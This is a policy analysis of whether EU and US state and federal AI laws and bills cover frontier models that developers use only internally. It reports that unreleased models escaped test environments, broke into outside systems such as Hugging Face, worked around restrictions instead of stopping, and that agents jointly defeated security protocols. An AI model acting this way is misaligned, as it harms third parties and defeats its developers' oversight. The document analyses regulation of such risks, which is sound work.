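Article 52 requires providers to notify the European Commission of a model above 10^25 operations. This duty can arise during training, so the Commission may learn of a model well before its release. But the Commission's FAQ describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A laboratory that planned from the start to keep a model to itself could argue that it has nothing to notify, at least until the model goes into use in the Union. The notification is also mainly about compute and, unless the provider disputes the classification, includes little about what the model can do or what the laboratory uses it for.

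The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. Providers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to assessing systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release, and to continuing to develop or use a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which is the ability that matters most in a model that writes research code.

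The outcome of the dispute about Recital 97 also determines when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sees a developer's risk findings. Signatories submit these findings in a Model Report, which is due when they place the model on the market. If internal use counts as placement, the report is due when that use begins. If it does not, a laboratory could assess an internal model every month and never send the AI Office a report on it.

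The AI Office may also learn about an internal model from the developer's report on a released one, possibly long after the developer started relying on the internal model. The Code requires the report to describe how the developer has used the released model, including in building or evaluating other models, and how it plans to improve that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

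The AI Office can also request information under Article 91 and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model directly under Article 92. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can demand access to the model, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses. These powers apply to general-purpose models, so a company that thinks its internal model falls outside the definition could challenge the request. And the AI Office has to know or suspect that a model exists before it can ask about it.

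### Enforcement since August 2026

Enforcement has not settled whether the Act covers internal models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions. These requests did not decide the Act's scope.

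The first real cases came from accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which attributed the broadest confirmed role in the incident to an "internal-only research model". A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

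Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the report, says the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information. The summary mentions no finding against either company.

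An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

Scannell's reading of the text is right. Putting into service requires somebody to supply a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the model to escape. The rule on real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much either, because it describes a deliberate trial. The Commission would have a better argument if OpenAI's staff in the Union had already been using the research model for ordinary work. The model would then have counted as placed on the market before it escaped, and the Commission would not need to rely on the escape.

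The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties for advanced models run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. This is easy to reconcile with Article 2(8) if the provider eventually releases the model, since the duties can then extend back to its development, but much harder if the model never leaves the laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can act before a model leaves testing.

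Incident reports are another source of disagreement. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software package distribution service. The Commission therefore seems to think that providers must report at least some escapes. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

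Even if the Commission establishes that the law covers internal models, its strongest remedies may not suit them. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall has little effect on a model that has no customers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead require safeguards such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider fixes the problem, which would also affect an internal model.

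## Do the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover internal use?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both explicitly mention internal use, so their coverage of it doesn't depend on an argument like the one about Recital 97. But most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, and the reports on internal use are confidential. According to AEI, Illinois's SB 315 has the same main elements, so it probably treats internal use similarly.

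### Why internal use matters

A model that only its developer's employees can use is safer in one respect, because a novice outside the company can't ask it for help making a biological weapon. But Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that internal use creates its own risks.

Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to those models. Inside the company, they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because these are more useful for research and the users are known employees. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other models. Some employees can rewrite the model's standing instructions, so a careless or malicious employee could cause it to do harm.

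Kwon and Casper's broadest argument is that decisions about internal use affect what the next public models can do and how soon they arrive, while outsiders see only the result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has set a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Incidents in 2026 gave the argument some support. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October, describes Claude acting on real websites in ways nobody intended. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The OpenAI research model involved in the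 Hugging Face break-in was also internal. At least part of this happened during tests, so there is less evidence about everyday internal use. Still, models affected outsiders while their developers were using them internally.

### What counts as deploying a model

Under SB 53, whether a developer must publish a report on an individual model depends on whether it "deploys" that model. Section 22757.11(e), in AGORA's copy of the statute, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Making a model available primarily to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

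A developer that gives METR access to an unreleased model for testing has therefore not deployed it. A free trial with ten thousand users is harder to classify. The developer could call it an evaluation, but if people mostly use the model for their own work, evaluation is probably not the primary purpose.

Corporate groups raise another difficulty, because the Act does not define "third party". It defines "affiliate", but uses the term only when adding up revenue. A parent company is a separate legal person from its subsidiary, so a laboratory that gives its model to its parent's staff has arguably deployed it to a third party. The laboratory would presumably argue that the group is one organisation. If a court agreed, a conglomerate could give an unreleased model to a hundred thousand employees and still call this internal use.

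When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, its main duty is to publish a transparency report under section 22757.12(c). It never has to publish one for a model it uses only internally, however heavily it relies on that model.

### The duties that apply before release

Other provisions of SB 53 apply to models that nobody outside the company has used. New York's law has nearly identical provisions, apart from whistleblower protection, and Kwon and Casper match the two laws by section number.

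| Duty | California | New York | Who has it in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety framework covers reviewing risk assessments before the developer deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally" | 22757.12(a)(4) | 1421(a)(4) | large frontier developers |
| The framework covers assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use | 22757.12(a)(10) | 1421(a)(10) | large frontier developers |
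| The developer sends the state summaries of its internal-use risk assessments | 22757.12(d) | 1422(b)(1) | large frontier developers |
| The developer reports critical safety incidents and notes any link to internal use | 22757.13(a)(4) and (c) | 1422(a)(4) and (c) | all frontier developers |
| The developer may not gag or punish certain whistleblowers | Labor Code 1107.1 | none | all frontier developers |

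A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a risk can qualify before release. Section 22757.12(a)(7) also requires the framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights.

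Because large developers must follow their own frameworks, a company that promised to assess its internal models every month and didn't could face a penalty. But the Act does not say how often or how strictly developers must assess internal models, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Kwon and Casper call them quarterly, but that is only the default. A developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. The duty covers summaries of "any assessment", so a developer whose framework provides for one assessment a year may have only one to summarise. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, legislators removed the internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosures in September 2025 and made them confidential.

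### What "extensively" leaves open

Neither state defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper call this a critical ambiguity, because the word could refer to how long the developer uses the model, how many people use it, or how much the company depends on its output. A two-week trial by 30 researchers is probably not extensive, while daily use by 3,000 engineers surely is. The developer decides the cases in between, because it writes the framework.

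The problem is real but smaller than Kwon and Casper suggest. They describe the internal-use duties as applying only when use is extensive, but California's law sets that condition only in section 22757.12(a)(4), on reviewing assessments before a decision. The duties to address internal risks in the framework and to send summaries apply to any internal use, however limited. A developer therefore can't avoid those two duties by arguing that only a few employees use the model, though it could still argue that they are testing it rather than using it.

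Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to decide which internal models a law covers. Coverage could depend on what the model does, for instance whether the company relies on its work or whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure. This test is close to the actual concern, but the regulator would depend on the company's description. Alternatively, the duties could begin once the total compute a developer has used for *running* a model passes a set limit, which is easier to check but may not reflect risk.

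A rough calculation shows that the second test could miss an AI agent that breaks into another company's network, even though it would cover engineers' daily use of a model. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token needs about 10^11 operations per token. If 1,000 engineers each use 10 million tokens a day, they use 10^21 operations a day in total and reach a limit of 10^23 after 100 days. A single agent that used 10 million tokens to break into the network would need 10^18 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the limit.

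### Models that change between reports

Developers release public models in versions because customers want a product that behaves consistently. An internal model has no such customers, so its developer can change it continually. Kwon and Casper describe a developer that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system's abilities may be very different, even though no single change looked important enough to report.

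Kwon and Casper see a partial remedy in the tests that large developers set for when a modified model requires new disclosures. These tests do not help with a purely internal model, because those disclosures are the transparency reports, which depend on deployment. For such a model, the state has to rely on the periodic summaries and any further checks the company has put in its framework.

### What the state can check

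Kwon and Casper's third objection is the most serious. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries without the test results or methods behind them, and the Act gives it no independent way to verify the summaries. When a company releases a model, users and researchers soon find its faults, but the Office has no such outside evidence about an internal model.

The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk should discourage outright lies. It will not expose an honest assessment based on weak tests, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

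Whistleblowers are more useful for oversight of internal use, since employees may be the only witnesses. California protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A large developer must also give monthly updates on the investigation to employees who use its anonymous internal channel.

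The whistleblower protections in California's act cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who uses an internal model every day may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law when reporting alarming behavior. The New York act has no whistleblower provisions of its own, according to Kwon and Casper.

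New York instead helps officials find out whom to supervise. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. California has no such register. Officials already know the largest laboratories, so the register will matter most for companies that few people think of as AI developers, such as a trading firm that trains a very large model for its own use. However, the register doesn't identify developers' internal models. New York's law also covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a laboratory that kept an internal model entirely in San Francisco.

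Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028, could address the lack of verification more directly. If auditors check a company against its own framework, they would have to examine internal use if the framework covers it, as frameworks must in California and New York. But a company that commits to little in its framework could pass the audit without revealing much about its internal models.

### The first year

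Little is public about how SB 53 has worked for internal models since it took effect in January 2026. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The office's first annual report is due by 1 January 2027, but the Act only requires it to cover critical safety incidents. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, though The Paypers reported in November that registration had opened.

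Even legislators may not see the internal-use summaries. Section 22757.13(e) allows state officials to send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Kwon and Casper read this as a power to pass on "reports" in general, but the section does not list the summaries. Leaving them out fits badly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and lawmakers have the least evidence from other sources about internal use.

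Incident reporting has not filled the gap. Introducing a bill to strengthen SB 53, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan writes that it is unclear whether any incident in the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the reporting threshold (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' voluntary reports.

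Bauer-Kahan has a bill to promote, but the text of SB 53 supports the point. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
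- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident. The second presumably requires a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is the most plausible, but it requires deception, and a model can escape from a test environment without deceiving anyone. A laboratory can therefore lose control of an internal model without owing the state an incident report. The European Commission has taken a stricter view under EU law, at least about OpenAI's RubyGems incident.

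### What California proposed in late 2026

Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws in September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. The recommendations followed on 18 November and include independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment" and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

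All of these could apply to a model before its release. A shutdown order suits an internal model better than the recall the Commission has threatened in Europe, because a company can stop running a model even if it has no customers. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

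Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Two other bills, AB 1 and SB 27, would change the treatment of internal use in very different ways.

Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would build on SB 53. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that it would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not just before releasing it. Bauer-Kahan's summary does not qualify this duty with a word like "extensively". Leaving out such a word would remove one ambiguity, but it would still be unclear when testing ends and use begins, as it is in the EU.

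The bill would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. Kwon and Casper pointed out in January that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. An evaluator working inside a laboratory could notice daily changes that a quarterly summary leaves out and check the evidence behind the company's conclusions. If the evaluators had enough access and expertise, this would answer Kwon and Casper's second and third objections better than anything in current state law.

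AB 1 would expand incident reporting to cover the recent losses of control. Developers would have 24 hours to report, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger. In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations.

SB 53 lets a company use an internal model however it likes if it writes the required documents and follows its own framework. SB 27, introduced by Josh Becker, would go further by restricting internal use itself. Mowshowitz lists limits on the share of compute a company may use for AI research and development, minimum spending on safety and security, and a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. The state could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or cap them. Some uses would be unlawful for a time even if the company had assessed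 them carefully.

The delay is the easier of the two main restrictions to justify, because it gives a company time to find faults in a model before the model helps to build another. The compute limit could have odd effects. If companies could spend a fifth of their computing power on AI research, one with a million chips could use 200,000, while one with 20,000 could use only 4,000. The larger company could also raise its allowance by buying more chips to serve customers. Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects some very good objections to SB 27's key provisions. He reports that the commentator Roon, who likes AB 1, is worried about caps based on a fraction of compute.

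### Three unreleased models

The table applies California's current law, and AB 1 as introduced, to three models that their developers use only internally. The first two took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the third took 3 × 10^25.

| Model and developer | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion in revenue | framework, confidential summaries and incident reports, with penalties | also a risk assessment before internal use, and embedded evaluators |
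| 2 × 10^26 operations, $50 million in revenue | incident reports, without civil penalties | almost certainly the same as for the first developer |
| 3 × 10^25 operations, $60 million a year spent on frontier research, no larger model | no duties | incident reports and probably a risk assessment before internal use, but no embedded evaluators |

The second developer's position would change most. Under SB 53's revenue test, this developer does not have to tell the state how it uses its best model unless there is a reportable incident. AB 1 would instead test whether a developer spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. At $2 per chip-hour, training the second model costs about $278 million, so its developer would exceed $100 million a year unless it spread the cost over several years. At the same price, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so AB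 1's lighter tier would mostly contain developers whose models fall between 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 operations.

How SB 53 treats the third model also depends on what else its developer has trained. If the company had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer. Its framework and summaries still wouldn't have to cover the smaller model, and the Act would only encourage it to report incidents involving that model. But the whistleblower rules refer to foundation models of any size, so a covered employee could warn the attorney general about the smaller one.

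## Whom would the federal proposals in the United States cover?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute defines a frontier model for regulatory purposes. Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, set a reporting threshold. Several members of Congress have proposed statutes, and the clearest proposals use the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations. They differ more on whether the rules would apply to a model before it is released. Meanwhile, the executive branch has been choosing models case by case.

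The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills.

The table compares four proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the two newest. A dash marks a point that its comparison leaves open. The table omits the Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, because that draft's frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act.

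| Proposal | Which models? | Which developers? | Does internal use count? | Who may change the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | any size | not for the ban on deployment | the energy secretary, with Congress's approval |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations | any size, with heavier duties in two upper tiers | yes, for risk reports, outside assessments and emergency orders | a Commerce Department official, who may only raise the thresholds |
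| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | advanced AI models | – | approval depends on release | – |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | frontier models | – | yes, testing comes before internal deployment | – |

### A ban that depends on release

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not require a system to be general-purpose, so unlike the state laws it would cover a weather model trained with that much computation. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

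The bill would bar developers from deploying a covered system unless they take part in the programme. It defines deploying as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. A laboratory that kept its best model on its own servers for its own staff would therefore not break the ban, even if that model wrote all the code for its successor. The department could ask the laboratory for information about the model but could not use the ban to stop the laboratory from running it.

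Other proposals at the time also focused on release. Dario Amodei was urging Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish risk plans before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). By then, unreleased models had broken into other companies' systems.

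### What the FRONTIER Act counts as a frontier model

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the draft as a federal framework for the development of frontier models, with deployment and consumer applications left largely to the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft's requirements closely followed the state laws and required large developers to report confidentially on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

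In July the two sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes most of its definitions from SB 53, including that of a frontier model. The bill adds that a foundation model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The words "or used" could cover internal models, because a company that runs a model only for its own business can still be using it in commerce.

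The bill's base definition of "artificial intelligence model" is no clearer than California's. It refers to a 2020 statute that defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system but does not define an AI model.

Like SB 53, the bill leaves unclear whether a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. It requires the developer to have trained the model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications". This wording suggests that only the company's own computing counts, but it does not rule out counting the original developer's as well.

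### Three tiers of developer

California sorts frontier developers by revenue. The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending on AI development, measured over the previous 36 months and recalculated every month:

- A *large* frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A *very large* one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

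All other frontier developers are in the lowest tier and, as in California, must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an independent auditor every year. Very large developers also need continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organisation". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that an auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, while a verification organisation judges whether a very large developer's safety practices are good enough.

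The results can differ a lot from California's. Each developer in this table has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer | California | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales and $2 billion of AI spending in three years | lower tier | lowest tier |
| Laboratory with sales of $20 million a year and the same spending | lower tier | large |
| Private university with revenue of $6 billion a year and $300 million of AI spending in three years | large | lowest tier |
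| Company with revenue of $4 billion a year and $15 billion of AI spending in three years | large | very large |

The spending test solves a problem in California's law, under which universities can reach a higher tier on revenue alone. The revenue threshold is also much lower than California's, at $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year.

But a developer must meet both tests, so a rich laboratory that sells nothing would still avoid the heavier duties. Safe Superintelligence, which was worth $32 billion according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would stay in the lowest tier if its revenue over three years did not exceed $50 million.

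The bill's definition of an affiliate, read literally, covers only companies linked "through an intermediary", so a laboratory would not have to add a direct parent's revenue to its own. This is presumably a drafting mistake.

The bill's lowest tier has no minimum revenue, so it would include any start-up that trained a frontier model. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not on start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That fairly describes the upper tiers but not the lowest. Unlike SB 53, the bill also lets the government fine such a start-up up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so one that reported an incident ten days late could in theory owe $10 million.

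### Internal use under the FRONTIER Act

A large developer's framework must cover how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. Unlike the California and New York laws, the bill does not limit this requirement with the vague term "extensive" use. Large developers must also send the government a summary of their assessment of internal-use risks every three months. They can change this schedule only if an official agrees, whereas California law requires only written notice.

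For very large developers, the verification organisation would have to examine internal use as well as release. It could see unredacted records and interview staff, and would have to report to the government and the company simultaneously at least every six months. Officials could then check the company's summaries, which California's Office of Emergency Services has no way to do. A developer in the middle tier would have only an annual compliance audit, which would test whether it kept its promises but not whether those promises were adequate.

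The incident rules are stricter than California's for every tier. Losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and the developer has 72 hours to report it. The Hugging Face break-in would very probably have qualified if the model involved was above the compute threshold. An internal research model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, could carry out the same break-in without triggering a report.

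The bill's strongest power also covers internal models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also notes that these orders can apply to internal models, but expresses doubt that the bill does enough to set up the office that would run the system.

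### Thresholds that can only rise

Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, and could raise but not lower them. The under secretary would have to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

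These instructions conflict. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it only if the aim is to keep the number of covered companies small. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the under secretary could not extend the law to cover it, and Congress would have to amend the statute.

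The July text would also have made it hard for states to fill that gap, because it would have barred them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. This rule would probably have blocked California's AB 1, which would lower the state's threshold to 10^25. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

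By December, the politics had changed, and three bills would leave stronger state laws in place: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. This matters for small developers because states could set a lower threshold than the federal one and cover developers that federal law would not. Trahan's revision still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to it.

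### Approval before release, or testing before use

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This has the same weakness as the Hawley-Blumenthal ban, because a company that never releases a model never has to apply. The bill would also use independent verification organisations, which might learn about internal models if they have enough access. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, where they could notice internal models that no licence application would cover.

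The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the federal proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and later a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment". Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

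The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of their development. CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Such rules would do little if they applied only to released models, because a company may never release the model that does the research.

Maloy's public case for the bill was narrower than the draft. In the Office of Rep. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said companies should have to show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". Testing before internal deployment would start much earlier, perhaps when the first team of engineers began to rely on a model. The draft's usefulness for internal models will depend on how it defines the start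 of internal deployment, which the EU has not clearly defined either.

Jacobs said the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changts". Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, although emergency orders would be available almost immediately. By METR's recent estimates, AI agents' time horizons are doubling every few months, so the models being tested in 2028 may be very different from those the drafters had in mind.

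### How the executive branch chooses models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the order as a turn towards overseeing the most powerful dual-use models, at least for their national security implications. This description explains the government's interest in a model but gives developers no measurable test for whether their own models are covered.

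Later events did little to clarify which models the framework covers. In August, the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) told the administration that "many questions of implementation remain" and that a predictable process would require a statute. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A laboratory in regular contact with officials may know what they expect, but a new company would struggle to find out whether the framework covers its model.

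The government has also used compulsory powers. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system. That seems right, because a developer that knows the government can take its product off the market will treat a "voluntary" review almost as a permit.

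Export controls can apply to a model without a general definition of a frontier model. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule did use a definition, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. An order to one company about one product needs no compute threshold, so officials could act against a small model with alarming hacking skills, which the FRONTIER Act could not cover. As a result, developers can't predict which of them will receive the next order.

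These export controls are poorly suited to regulating internal use because they restrict transfers to other countries and, for controlled technology, to foreign nationals inside the United States. An order might therefore prevent some of a laboratory's foreign staff from accessing an unreleased model, but it would be much harder to use export law to stop American engineers from running that model in the United States.

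Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The audits could reveal more about internal models than the export orders did but, as with those orders, no statute defines who counts as a frontier developer.

Congress could confirm these powers or restrict them. The MONITOR Act would in effect write current practice into law. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not then have used export controls for that purpose, though it might still have cited other national security reasons. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes a similar complaint about a draft that Anthropic was circulating, which would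 arguably make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

### Should a federal law cover internal use?

The main argument for covering internal use is that the recent accidents involved models that were not for sale. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders in September that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", and for mandatory independent audits.

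A release-based law may also give companies a reason to keep their most capable models internal. If approval takes months, a company can delay applying and use the model to build a better one. Keeping the model internal would protect the public from misuse by people outside the company, but the risks from automated research would remain. Federal law has a practical advantage over state law because a company can't avoid it by moving an internal model from New York to California.

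Opponents worry about secrecy and delay. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics objected to the Great American AI Act's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". Information about unreleased models is commercially valuable, and a government office that collected it from every laboratory would be an attractive target for spies. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this risk, but not remove it, by restricting access to officials who need to know and letting companies impose security rules on outside assessors.

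Delay is a bigger problem for mandatory testing before internal use than for mandatory reporting. Suppose a laboratory produces a new version of its model every week and government testing takes two weeks. Its engineers and safety researchers would always be working with a version at least two weeks old, though the safety researchers need the newest model to find its faults. An exemption for evaluation and safety research would help only if officials could distinguish that work from ordinary use.

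In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal targets the activity that makes internal models most worrying, and it would apply whether or not a model has been released. It would still need to define who must report. Almost every software company now uses AI to write code, so without a size or capability test, a start-up that used a coding assistant to build a small model would also have to file a disclosure.

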